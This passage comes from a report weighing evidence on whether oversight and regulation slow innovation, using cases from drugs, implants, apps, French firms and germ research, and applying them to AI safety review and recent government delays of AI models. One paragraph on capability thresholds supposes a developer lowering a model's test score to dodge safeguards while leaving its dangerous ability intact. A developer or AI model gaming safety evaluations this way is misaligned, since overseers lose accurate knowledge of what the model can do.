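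Fewer patents might still be a good result. In a summary of their paper, He and Tian warn that without the analysts, managers might have wasted money on long-term projects, in which case the analysts helped shareholders. As evidence against this, they cite a finding that an extra citation per patent goes with a 3% higher market value, but market value measures the benefit to a company's owners, not to society.

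Guo, Pérez‐Castrillo and Toldra‐Simats (2019), in *Firms' Innovation Strategy under the Shadow of Analyst Coverage*, examined more than 3,300 US companies from 1990 to 2012. Those followed by more financial analysts spent less on their own research but bought more innovative companies and invested more in start-ups. Accounting rules help to explain the switch, because research spending reduces earnings immediately, while companies can usually record an acquisition as an asset. Once Guo and colleagues allowed for these purchases, the link between more analysts and fewer patents was no longer statistically significant. Companies that cut research when more analysts followed them later produced more patents, which suggests that some of the research had been wasteful. However, the cuts were associated with less radical innovations, while the acquisitions and start-up investments were associated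 with more radical ones.

This is more reassuring for shareholders than for society. A company that buys an inventive start-up gains ideas that society already had, so its patent count can recover even if the total number of inventions has fallen. Safety oversight could have a similar effect if an AI developer reviewed what its own staff built but approved the products of companies it acquired with little or no review. The developer would keep releasing new features, but fewer of them would come from its own engineers.

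In China, the main result is the opposite. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Innovation* also uses brokerage mergers and closures, and finds that companies that lost analysts then produced fewer and lower-quality innovations. The loss of analysts who wrote about innovation drove the decline. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Analysts’ Site Visits and Corporate Innovation*, found that Chinese companies invested more in research when visiting analysts asked about innovation. This finding is weaker evidence on its own, because analysts may ask more such questions at companies that already have ambitious plans. Together, though, the Chinese studies make it hard to argue that scrutiny itself discourages research, and what the analysts ask about seems to matter too.

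### Busy directors and independent directors

Directors are closer to the decisions than analysts are, and they can dismiss the chief executive. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, in *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (2011), looked at how independent directors of large US companies spent their time. They called monitoring intense if most of those directors sat on at least two of the three main oversight committees (audit, pay and nominations). Such boards were better at oversight. They were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results, and they allowed less excess pay and earnings manipulation. But their companies made worse acquisitions and innovated less. Faleye and his co-authors attribute this to weaker advice from directors who spend most of their time monitoring.

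Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017), in *Independent boards and innovation*, appear to contradict them. Using regulatory changes, they found that companies obtained more patents and more total citations after moving to independent boards. However, the companies concentrated on crowded and familiar areas of technology. Most of the extra citations went to incremental patents in the middle of the citation range, and the number of very highly cited patents did not change significantly.

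The two findings are compatible because a board can consist almost entirely of independent directors without keeping most of them busy on oversight committees. Faleye and his co-authors measured something closer to the amount of policing, and more of it went with less innovation. The study by Balsmeier and colleagues suggests that a simple count of patents can mislead, because a company under a more independent board may look more inventive while its research becomes more conventional. If safety oversight had that effect at an AI developer, the number of launches might rise, with more of them being small improvements to the assistant and fewer being anything like the bill-switching agent. However, Balsmeier and colleagues did not find that breakthroughs had become rarer, only that most of the additional output was not breakthroughs.

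Some evidence also links friendlier boards to more patents. Co-opted directors are those who joined the board after the chief executive took office, and they may therefore feel more loyal to her. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* reports that each additional co-opted director is associated with about 0.19 more patents a year at a typical company. This association comes mainly from co-opted directors who also count as independent. It might mean that chief executives take more risks when they trust their directors. But a chief executive who runs an inventive company well may also keep her job longer, so more directors join during her tenure.

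### Evaluators who mark down novelty

Unusual ideas can also fail at review, even when oversight hasn't deterred people from proposing them. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals among 142 expert evaluators, each of whom scored 15 without knowing who had written them. The more novel proposals received lower scores. Evaluators were also harsher on proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws.

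Evaluators were assigned at random, so the novel proposals' lower scores can't be explained by stricter evaluators happening to review them. Some of these proposals may still have deserved their low scores, since the experiment did not measure what the research would have discovered.

A shortage of attention can produce a similar pattern. Piezunka and Dahlander, in *Distant Search, Narrow Attention* (2015), analysed more than 100,000 suggestions from outsiders to 922 organisations. Organisations usually ask the public for ideas that their own staff would not have, yet as these organisations received more suggestions, they increasingly favoured those close to what they already knew.

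This complicates Aghion and Tirole's advice to keep superiors somewhat overloaded, which assumes that superiors approve proposals they have no time to investigate. In a suggestion system, an idea that nobody has time to consider is not pursued. Overload therefore protects unusual ideas when work can continue unless someone objects, but blocks them when work needs approval first. Most safety review at AI developers requires approval first, so a burst of submissions before a launch season could hurt the strangest proposals most, even if reviewers did not intend to be stricter.

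Managers inside companies also undervalue novelty, according to research by Vijaya Venkataramani, Kathryn Bartol and their co-authors reported in Maryland Smith's *Why Managers Reject Great Ideas* (2025). MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Great Ideas Die on Managers' Desks* describes their three studies. At a ceramics technology company, the researchers collected 12 ideas from employees, had experts rate their novelty, and showed them to all the middle managers. The managers tended to reject the more novel ideas as impractical or risky. Participants in a laboratory experiment did the same after watching an employee pitch an idea, as did supervisors in an innovation contest at a battery maker.

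In all three studies, managers who took advice from people in a wider range of jobs were less biased. In the laboratory study, participants talked for ten minutes with two other "managers", who either knew about the same field or came from different ones. The mixed groups were more open to novel ideas afterwards, which makes a causal effect more plausible. At the battery maker, supervisors knew who had proposed each idea and thought more highly of those from well-connected employees. Supervisors might therefore reject a good idea from an engineer with few friends in the company that they could have accepted from a popular colleague.

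Some managers reject new ideas because they feel threatened. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Territorial Managers Stifle Innovation* describes a study of 131 managers at four Chinese technology companies. Managers whose peers held them in low regard were especially unlikely to endorse very novel ideas from their staff. In another experiment, with 330 people playing team leaders, low status had less effect on participants who had first reflected on identifying closely with their company. These findings seem less relevant to safety reviewers, who rarely compete with product teams to invent things. But reviewers could become territorial about their methods and resist a new kind of agent because their established tests do not fit it.

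In these company studies, the experts rated how novel the ideas were, not how good they were. A manager who rejects novel ideas more often may be right to do so if more of them fail. Safety reviewers have an even stronger reason to be wary of novelty, because a new product, unlike a familiar one, has no record of what goes wrong. If the four engineers propose an agent unlike anything the company has released, the reviewer has good reason to be cautious because she doesn't know how it might fail. Her caution becomes bias if she is still harder on the agent after the engineers have shown that it is as safe as a familiar one.

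### When attention from above helps

Attention from senior managers can also help an idea. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Attention From Top Managers Impacts Innovation* describes a study of 50 large biopharmaceutical companies that bought licences to outside knowledge between 1997 and 2006. A standard licence, which comes with no ongoing help from the seller, was more likely to lead to a radically new product when top managers paid attention to it. The researchers measured attention through press announcements and news articles about each deal. They controlled for features such as the deal's size and stage, but managers may have publicised the licences they already thought most promising.

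In the same study, companies whose own scientists worked across many therapeutic areas were less likely to make something radical out of a standard licence. Engineers who spend half their week preparing documents for safety reviewers may likewise have less attention left for an unfamiliar idea, even if they expect the reviewers to approve it.

The conflicting results may arise partly because supportive attention helps and controlling attention hurts. The Chinese analysts who wrote about innovation gave companies a reason to pursue it, and the pharmaceutical managers made a project more important to their staff, whereas the phone factory's managers compared each worker's movements with a chart. But people often judge which kind of attention a study involved from its results, which makes the explanation circular. It is better to ask what the overseer was checking, when, and what happened next.

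What an overseer checks can matter more than how closely she looks. The factory's engineers tracked output even on the curtained lines, where workers experimented freely. The workers had objected to people checking how they moved their hands. Similarly, a safety reviewer who asks whether the bill-switching agent can leak a password lets the engineers prevent leaks in any way they like, while one who insists on a particular design for storing passwords takes away that freedom.

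The timing of scrutiny matters because a half-finished idea is usually hard to defend. Workers behind the curtain could test an improvement and produce evidence before anyone asked for it. This would be a reason for AI developers to let teams experiment before review, but only where the experiments themselves are safe. The Hugging Face break-in began during testing, so developers can't assume that danger begins at launch.

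The power to punish has a less straightforward effect. It probably explains much of the American results on analysts, since managers who were hard to remove gave in less. But the factory workers hid their methods even though the punishments were mild and some of the people who interrupted them had no authority over the line. Having to explain themselves was enough to make them hide their methods, so even a safety group that can only make recommendations might discourage people.

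### How closely these overseers resemble an AI safety team

None of the overseers in these studies has quite the same job as an AI safety reviewer.

| Overseer | What they mainly look at | What they can do | Whom they protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory manager | Workers' movements and output | Make workers follow the written procedure | The company |
| Financial analyst | Accounts, forecasts and site visits | Lower a forecast or recommendation | Investors |
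| Company director | What the chief executive and auditors report | Replace the chief executive | Shareholders |
| Evaluator of proposals | A written proposal or a pitch | Give a low score or withhold support | The funder or employer |
| AI safety reviewer | Test results, safeguards and documents | Ask for evidence, delay a project or recommend changes | Anyone the system might harm |

The evaluators are the closest match to safety reviewers because both must judge an unfamiliar project from an incomplete description, before anyone knows how it will turn out. The evaluators' bias against novelty is therefore the finding most likely to apply at an AI developer, although safety reviewers judge a project's danger rather than its promise.

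The factory is a poor model for launch review, which examines a product at a few points instead of watching its makers all day. It is a better model for the security rules that OpenAI tightened in 2026, because those affect everyday research. Even there, the comparison is imperfect, because a line worker repeats the same task 2,400 times a shift and knows it better than any manager could. An engineer lacks that experience with a model that has capabilities no earlier model had, so her confidence in a shortcut deserves less trust.

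Financial analysts are the least similar to safety reviewers. They cannot stop a project and usually know little about it. They affect research because the company must report a number on a fixed date, and safety review has no real equivalent. Directors have more power, but they mostly watch the chief executive and may never meet the staff who have most of the ideas.

These differences make it unwise to apply the numbers to AI developers. A 10% rise in output behind a curtain does not mean that a developer would get 10% more good ideas by relaxing its reviews. The studies also measured output, patents or approval, none of which accounts for the harm a bad idea might do to outsiders. If the curtain had also caused a serious accident on another line, the curtained lines would still have shown a 10% rise.

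## What did stricter rules do to innovation in medicine, software and science?

When a government tightens the rules for a whole industry, researchers can compare what people invent before and after, or compare people the rules cover with people they don't. Economists call such an event a natural experiment, meaning one that nobody planned. These events resemble safety oversight more than a financial analyst's visit does, because a regulator or a court can keep a product off the market.

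Innovation suffered by at least one measure in all five cases, which cover new medicines, medical implants, phone apps, French companies and research on deadly germs. It is harder to find out whether the missing ideas were good, because nobody can test a drug that no company developed.

### Proof that a drug works

Until 1962, an American drug company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to object. From 1959, a Senate committee heard complaints that companies were selling slight variations on old drugs at high prices and exaggerating what the drugs could do. Reports then came from Europe of deformed babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, a drug the FDA had kept off the American market. Congress passed amendments that required companies to prove that a new drug worked, removed the FDA's deadline, and gave the agency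 control over tests on patients.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the drugs made from a single chemical that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of 61%. Other new drugs, mostly combinations of existing ones, fell from 298 a year to 94.

The number of new chemicals had already dropped before the law, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted, so the industry might have been running out of ideas. To allow for this, Peltzman predicted each year's new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of chemicals already discovered. His formula fitted the ups and downs of 1948–62 well. It predicted a recovery to about 41 a year, and he blamed the law for the entire gap between that prediction and the actual number. That is a strong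 conclusion to draw from 15 years of data, but a comparison with Britain supports it. The United States gained 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61 and 0.52 in 1966–71.

Peltzman's more controversial claim is that the law did not raise the average quality of new drugs. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, they would have prescribed less of a new drug after gaining some experience with it. But the new chemicals of 1960–62 had 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories both after one year and after four. From such figures he estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. He estimated that one year's new drugs before the law gave patients about $43 million of surplus in their first year on the market, while patients wasted only $0.4 million on drugs that disappointed. He concluded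 that the law cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on all their prescriptions.

Such studies met an "exceedingly chilly reception" from the policy community, according to a Cato Institute essay. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on Peltzman's article in the same journal. One weak point is the assumption that doctors learn from experience whether a drug works. A doctor who sees a patient recover can't tell whether the patient would have recovered anyway, so a useless drug might keep its sales for decades. But Peltzman found some evidence that doctors were learning. He identified 16 drugs from before the law that reviewers at the American Medical Association (AMA) had doubts about, and their market share fell by an average of 12.9% a year.

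The AMA's reviews also provide a check on drug quality that doesn't depend on sales. To be as strict as possible, Peltzman counted a reviewed drug as doubtful whenever the AMA's text could be read that way.

| Year of introduction | Not shown to be effective | Less effective or more expensive than an alternative | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | 8 (10%) | 8 (10%) | 64 (80%) |
| 1964–70 | 2 (2%) | 7 (7%) | 85 (90%) |

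The share of doubtful drugs fell by half, which is some evidence against the claim that quality did not improve. But with so few drugs, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, and Peltzman considered the evidence too weak to rely on. He also found that state welfare programmes, which listed the drugs they would pay for, were no more likely to list drugs introduced after the law than older ones.

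If the improvement in the AMA's reviews is real, applying its percentages to the yearly averages suggests that nearly three-quarters of the roughly 25 drugs lost each year would have counted as effective. The law would then have been worthwhile only if the average doubtful drug did almost three times as much harm as the average effective drug did good. A drug that merely fails to work probably does much less harm than that, but a drug like thalidomide does far more.

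The case for the law therefore depends largely on safety, which Peltzman left out of this article. He reported from separate work that counting unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs makes the law look worse, because its demands for information delay both kinds. The FDA had also kept thalidomide off the market under the old rules. Some American doctors had still received it for experiments, and the new law would have regulated those more tightly.

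Many large hospitals let a specialised committee decide which drugs to stock. A year after their introduction, the new chemicals of 1960–62 had 5.6% of hospital sales in their drug categories, compared with 14.0% of sales elsewhere. After four years, the hospital share had risen to 11.8%, while the share elsewhere was still 13.6%. The committees had mostly delayed drugs that they later accepted. If they had been screening out useless drugs, the share elsewhere should have fallen towards the hospital share as ordinary doctors gradually came to agree with the committees.

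Regulation may also have changed which companies develop new drugs. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon found that regulation had been a major cause of higher costs and risks in drug development, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. A small company may have only one product, and so be unable to spread the cost of a failed application over many products as a large company can.

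More recent evidence suggests that delay can do great harm in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. But companies still had to test those vaccines on tens of thousands of people, so the finding supports faster review but doesn't show that review was unnecessary.

### Five cents' worth of plastic

Courts oversee safety too, but they act after somebody has been hurt. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. The FDA had approved its product, and surgeons liked it until the implants began to break up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had sold Vitek the plastic. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of it. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.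 Its total revenue from these implants had been a few thousand dollars.

DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, including heart valves and pacemakers, which were unrelated to the jaw. Other suppliers did the same. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) cites a survey in which about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits.

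Their model shows why a supplier might leave instead of raising its price. Implant makers differ in how much they gain from the material, so at price p a fraction 1 − p of them buy it. If the material costs nothing to produce, the supplier earns most by charging 0.5, and half of the makers buy. If each unit sold also brings an expected legal cost of l, the best price rises to (1 + l)/2 and the fraction who buy falls to (1 − l)/2. A quarter of the makers buy when l is 0.5. Once l reaches 1, any price that covers the legal cost is too high to attract a buyer, so the supplier leaves the market.

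Leaving the implant market cost the polymer suppliers almost nothing, because they sold only about $1 of polymers for implants for every $20,000 they sold to other industries. The implant makers had to search for new materials and stockpile old ones, which took resources away from new products.

To measure the effect, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits had started, to isolate the effect on other implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. Patenting by American companies also fell relative to patenting by foreign companies, which had easier access to foreign plastics. Patients' wariness of all implants would not easily explain that difference, because it would have hurt foreign manufacturers too. The FDA also approved fewer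 new implants. In the published version of the study, Galasso and Luo (2022) confirm the large effect on implants and find no significant effect on the suppliers' own patenting.

The missing implants do not seem to have been the bad ones. Patents of both high and low value declined, and both large and small companies patented less. There is also no obvious reason why losing a supplier should stop dangerous designs more often than safe ones, since careful pacemaker companies needed plastic as much as careless ones did. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but this is not an estimate of the net loss, because they did not subtract the benefit of having fewer implants that fail.

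In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had taken no part in designing or making the implants. Patients could still sue the manufacturers, who were in the best position to make implants safer. Implant patenting began to recover gradually about four or five years later. It never rose above its normal level to make up for the earlier decline, which suggests that companies had lost ideas rather than just postponed them. Galasso and Luo present this part of their analysis as illustrative, since much else could have changed in five years, but it fits the rest of their account.

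Lawsuits against manufacturers themselves seem to do more limited damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) followed leading device companies and found that lawsuits over one type of device led both the defendants and their competitors to introduce fewer new products of that type. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and the companies did not slow their patenting. This suggests that the implant disaster spread so widely because many unrelated products depended on the same few suppliers.

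### A generation of missing apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gave people rights over their personal data, required companies to protect that data, and allowed fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever was larger. It applied to any company in the world that handled EU residents' data.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Android store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018 the number available had fallen by about a third. The apps that disappeared were mostly little used and together accounted for about 3% of all usage. Apps that asked for sensitive information, such as the user's location or contacts, were also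 about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as other apps. So this part of the loss looks fairly selective.

The number of new apps entering the store fell by 47%. The number that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell by 44%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40%, so the law stopped successful apps at almost the same rate as unsuccessful ones.

When a law makes apps more expensive to run, developers can drop the existing ones that nobody wants, but they have to guess how popular a new one will be. Suppose 1,000 developers each have an idea for an app, 50 of the ideas would become hits, and a new law leads 472 of the developers to give up. If they can all predict their success perfectly, only those with failures give up, and users still get all 50 hits. If none of them can predict it at all, about 24 of the hits are lost. The 40% fall in the most successful apps corresponds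 to losing 20 of the 50, which is close to what would happen if success were completely unpredictable. Janßen and colleagues calculate that the correlation between the quality developers expected and the quality they achieved was only about 0.12, where 1 would mean perfect foresight and 0 none.

If people are bad at predicting payoffs, many of the ideas that authors drop because the payoff looks small would have had a large one, so the loss is greater than it seemed earlier. The four engineers might drop their bill-switching agent because they expect a few thousand users when it would have had millions.

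The value of the lost apps depends on what else people can use. Janßen and colleagues estimate that once every app on the market dates from after the law, consumer surplus would be 32% lower if apps disappear at random, and 17.5% lower if developers have the slight foresight that the data suggest. If apps disappear at random but are much better substitutes for one another than the main estimate assumes, the loss is about 13%. There may also have been too many apps before the law, since each costs money to develop and many take users from a rival. Janßen and colleagues find that this would be true if the benefit to users before the law had been less than 28% of their estimate.

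None of these figures includes the benefit of privacy, which was the purpose of the law. Consumer surplus is estimated from what people choose, and when Janßen and colleagues added privacy to their model, people appeared to prefer apps that asked for more sensitive information. This is probably because useful apps ask for more or because users don't read the request, since few people can want to hand over their contacts. Either way, the method can't measure a harm that people don't notice when they install an app.

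Janßen and colleagues used estimates from other studies, in which people valued avoiding one sensitive request at between $0.25 and $2.50 a year. The average app made 1.42 such requests before the law and 1.32 afterwards. For someone with 45 apps, the improvement would be worth between about $1 and $11 a year, compared with a loss of about $29 from missing apps. Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. Janßen and colleagues say that they do not rely heavily on their dollar estimates of surplus. Counting requests also leaves out most of what the law requires, such as keeping data secure and deleting it when a user asks, and it ignores the people in a user's contact list, who never installed the app.

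A bigger uncertainty is how much of the decline the law caused. The law reached so far beyond Europe that no unaffected region was left for comparison. Apps from Israel, India, Japan and other distant countries disappeared at about the same rate as European ones. Entry also began falling before the law took effect, on Apple's store as well as Google's. Janßen and colleagues argue that developers saw the law coming, but the rush to make phone apps may have been ending anyway. Other causes could more easily explain the slower decline in new apps than the sudden wave of exits in one quarter, which is hard to explain without the law.

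A survey of 650 German developers gives the most direct evidence that they held apps back. One in 11 said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed, and one in seven said they had withdrawn one. Those shares are much smaller than a fall of almost half, but they cover only developers who were still in business and exclude apps that nobody started to build.

### French companies with 49 employees

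A French company with 50 or more employees has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative, among other duties. Because a successful invention usually makes a company grow, these duties give a company with 49 employees a reason to avoid inventing, even though nobody judges its inventions.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. To test whether this was only because unambitious companies stay small, they looked at what companies did when demand grew in foreign markets they already exported to. Most innovated more in response, but companies just under the threshold responded much less. These companies appear to have been turning down opportunities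 to grow.

To estimate the rules' total effect, Aghion and his colleagues modeled them as a tax on profit. A tax of about 2.6% would produce the pattern they observed and reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from companies that innovate less once they reach a certain size, so counting only those that stay at 49 employees would miss it. The model does not include what workers gain from a safety committee or a works council.

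The rules discouraged only incremental improvements to existing technology. Radical innovation, which Aghion and colleagues identified by later citations and by how unusual a patent's wording was, did not fall. If crossing the threshold costs a company 10 units, an improvement worth 8 is no longer worth making, but a breakthrough worth 40 still is. A company that will pay the cost anyway does best to grow well past the threshold.

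Aghion and colleagues caution that the damage may be smaller than 5.7% suggests if the lost inventions were all minor. But thousands of minor improvements add up, and a slightly safer brake or a cheaper way to make insulin might count as minor.

Other labour rules seem to have the opposite effect. Griffith and Macartney (2014), cited by Aghion and colleagues, compared the patents of multinational companies' subsidiaries in different countries. Subsidiaries did less radical innovation where the law made it harder to dismiss workers, but no less incremental innovation. A plausible explanation is that protection against dismissal makes it expensive to close a failed project, and radical projects fail more often. The French threshold instead adds a cost to growing, which a big success can easily cover.

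The same distinction could matter in safety review. Paperwork mostly deters small ideas, as in the earlier model. But if engineers lose standing in the company when a reviewer rejects their ideas, they would probably stop proposing strange ones. A company could have both problems, and its staff would then propose only fairly large, fairly conventional projects.

### Anthrax and Ebola

After someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress tightened control of research on dangerous germs. Laboratories had to register with the government, restrict access and have their staff pass background checks. At the same time, Congress greatly increased funding for research on defences against biological attack.

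*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined the published research on anthrax and Ebola. Papers became two to five times as expensive, measured by the research money awarded per paper. A simple count would miss this harm, because the numbers of papers and researchers both grew after 2002. Researchers also left the field at a higher rate, which did not happen among those studying *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover.

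The rules probably caused only part of the rise in cost. A field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend much of it on new buildings and equipment, and its best ideas may already have had funding. Later grants may also have supported larger projects that produced fewer but better papers. Still, some of the money must have gone to locks, guards and paperwork, and more funding can't easily make up for scientists' lost time.

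A paper about anthrax can be dangerous, so fewer papers per dollar is not always a loss. If the rules prevented even one theft of a deadly strain, they could have been worth all the lost research. Dias and colleagues measured only the research, and nobody can count how many thefts the rules prevented.

Their method matters more for AI than their exact figures. An AI developer that doubles its research spending but launches only 20% more features has become less productive. But the developer would also have to work out how much of the extra spending went on oversight and how much on, say, more expensive chips.

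### Can regulation encourage innovation?

Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovate, an idea known as the Porter hypothesis. Pollution is often a sign of waste, they said, and a company that has to reduce it may discover a cheaper way to make its product. The weak form of the hypothesis holds that regulation leads to inventions that help companies comply, and the strong form adds that those inventions save or earn companies more than they spend on complying.

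There is better evidence for the weak form. In a 1997 study included in Galasso and Luo's review, Jaffe and Palmer found that companies spent more on research when environmental rules cost them more, though this did not clearly lead to more patents. The companies may have needed the extra research just to stay where they were.

Fear of lawsuits can also encourage research. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American companies that spent more on liability insurance also did more research relative to their size. This is only a correlation, and companies with complicated products may need more insurance and more research. A 2017 study by Galasso and Luo, which is more convincing, found that companies patented fewer medical devices when American states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. Doctors who fear being sued want equipment that makes mistakes less likely, so some of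 the demand for it disappears when that fear fades.

Different incentives explain the apparent conflict with the implant study. A doctor who might be sued for a botched operation can avoid the lawsuit by buying a safer instrument, which gives somebody a reason to invent it. DuPont didn't design the jaw implants, so it couldn't make them safer and could reduce its risk only if it stopped selling. Liability is more likely to encourage innovation when it falls on someone who can prevent the harm. Porter himself did not think all rules were good for invention. In 1990 he called for an overhaul of American product liability, which he considered "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation".

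Regulation might also help by making people trust new products. Peltzman describes how this could have worked for drugs. If many drugs on the market are useless, doctors will distrust them all, and companies with good drugs will lose sales. An honest inspector would help everyone, but a private one would struggle to earn enough money, because doctors could learn its verdicts without paying and might not believe verdicts that drug companies had paid for. A government inspector could solve this problem, and sales of new drugs might then rise enough to pay for the extra tests.

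FDA certification doesn't seem to have made doctors quicker to prescribe new drugs in the 1960s. New chemicals launched after the law had 3.9% of prescriptions in their categories a year later, compared with 8.3% for those launched before it. But trust may take decades to build, and Peltzman's data end in 1970. Nobody knows how many people would take a new medicine today if only its maker had checked it.

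The privacy law's effects were similarly mixed. The average new app had more users after the law took effect. Greater confidence in apps may have contributed, but each new app would have gained users anyway because about half as many were competing for attention. Total use of new apps fell, so any gain in trust did not make up for the missing apps.

Porter's argument would be strongest for AI developers if a safeguard made a whole class of products possible, as Google's User Alignment Critic might do for browsing agents. The inventions that followed environmental rules suggest that engineers will look for such safeguards if they have to, but not that the search always recovers its cost.

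### What carries over to AI

The finding about apps probably applies best to AI features, because most of them, including the bill-switching agent, are also software whose popularity is hard to guess. If review adds the same work to every proposal, the company should expect to lose some future successes along with the failures. But a reviewer can see at once that the agent will hold passwords and spend money, even though its engineers may have no idea how many people will use it. If reviewers demand more of projects with visible dangers, the company need not lose hits and failures equally, just as the privacy law removed intrusive apps from the store faster than others.

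A few AI developers supply models to thousands of smaller companies, some of which work in risky fields such as medicine. If a developer earns very little from a start-up that interprets X-rays but could face a large lawsuit over one of the start-up's mistakes, it has the same reason to refuse service that DuPont had in the implant case. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen. The good ideas would then be lost at the start-up, while the developer's records would show only a change to its terms of use.

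Capability thresholds in safety frameworks resemble the French threshold because crossing one brings new duties. A developer might therefore hold a model just below a threshold, as some French companies stay at 49 employees. But having 50 employees isn't dangerous, so staying below the French threshold prevents no harm. If a developer makes a model slightly worse at breaking into computers to avoid the extra safeguards, that may be what the threshold is for. The change is a loss if it also weakens useful abilities, or if it only lowers the model's test score and leaves the dangerous ability intact.

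The percentages do not apply to AI developers. A drug company had to run trials that lasted years, whereas an AI feature may pass review in weeks or skip most of it. The laws also covered entire industries, so a drug that was too expensive to test in the United States lost its largest market no matter which company owned it. When reviewers at one AI developer turn down a feature, a rival can still release it. Rules that apply to every AI developer are closer to the drug law in this respect, and their effects need to be studied separately.

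The estimates of lost benefit are even less suited to AI, because they mostly measure what products are worth to the people who buy or use them. That is a reasonable start for a painkiller, since the patient who might benefit is also the one who loses out if it doesn't work. It works less well for an app that collects other people's phone numbers. If a model can break into the computers of companies that have never used it, most of the possible harm falls on people who don't use it, so a study of its customers would find a large benefit and almost no harm.

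## Have AI laws and government reviews slowed AI developers?

Governments have delayed some AI products. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, one for 19 days. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a government request that kept GPT-5.6 from the public for 13 days. It is much less clear whether AI laws have stopped anyone from pursuing a good idea. The best studies cover people who use AI rather than companies that build it, and many of the laws are too new to have had measurable effects.

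### What managers say they would do

For *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?*, Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb (2022) ran an online experiment with more than a thousand American managers. They randomly assigned some to read about possible AI regulation, then asked all of them about ethics and their plans for AI. Those who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency, but intended to adopt less AI. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy, including its ethics, and less on training staff or buying AI software.

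Random assignment makes it likely that the information caused these differences. But a manager's intentions just after reading about a law may poorly predict what her company buys a year later. The experiment also can't show whether managers would drop good uses of AI or bad ones. It applies only indirectly to AI developers. If customers buy less AI, developers have less reason to build it, though customers who worry about safety might also pay more for a safer product.

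Another experiment suggests that worried managers can reject good uses of AI. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020), participants played managers deciding whether to use AI for hiring or lending. After reading that algorithms are inescapably biased, they tended to choose human decision-makers, even when the AI would have reduced gender and racial disparities. They had read activists' arguments rather than laws, but they also expected more lawsuits.

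### A month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. OpenAI restored it in late April after responding to the authority's concerns.

The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe, using records from GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered about 8,000 people. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT and then recovered, while more people in Italy began using tools that bypass internet blocks.

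The same economists got a different result with a larger sample of more than 36,000 people. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italy with France and Portugal and finds that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%. The average Italian in that study made about six recorded contributions a week, so the gain is roughly one extra contribution every two and a half weeks. Access also increased knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%.

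The ban therefore seems to have caused some disruption, but how much depends heavily on which programmers and days one counts. All three papers also measure the loss of one tool while others remained available, including GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant that worked throughout the ban.

None of this shows how the ban affected OpenAI's own research. The programmers were OpenAI's customers, and losing Italian customers for a month doesn't necessarily slow a company's research.

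### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners who defend computer systems.

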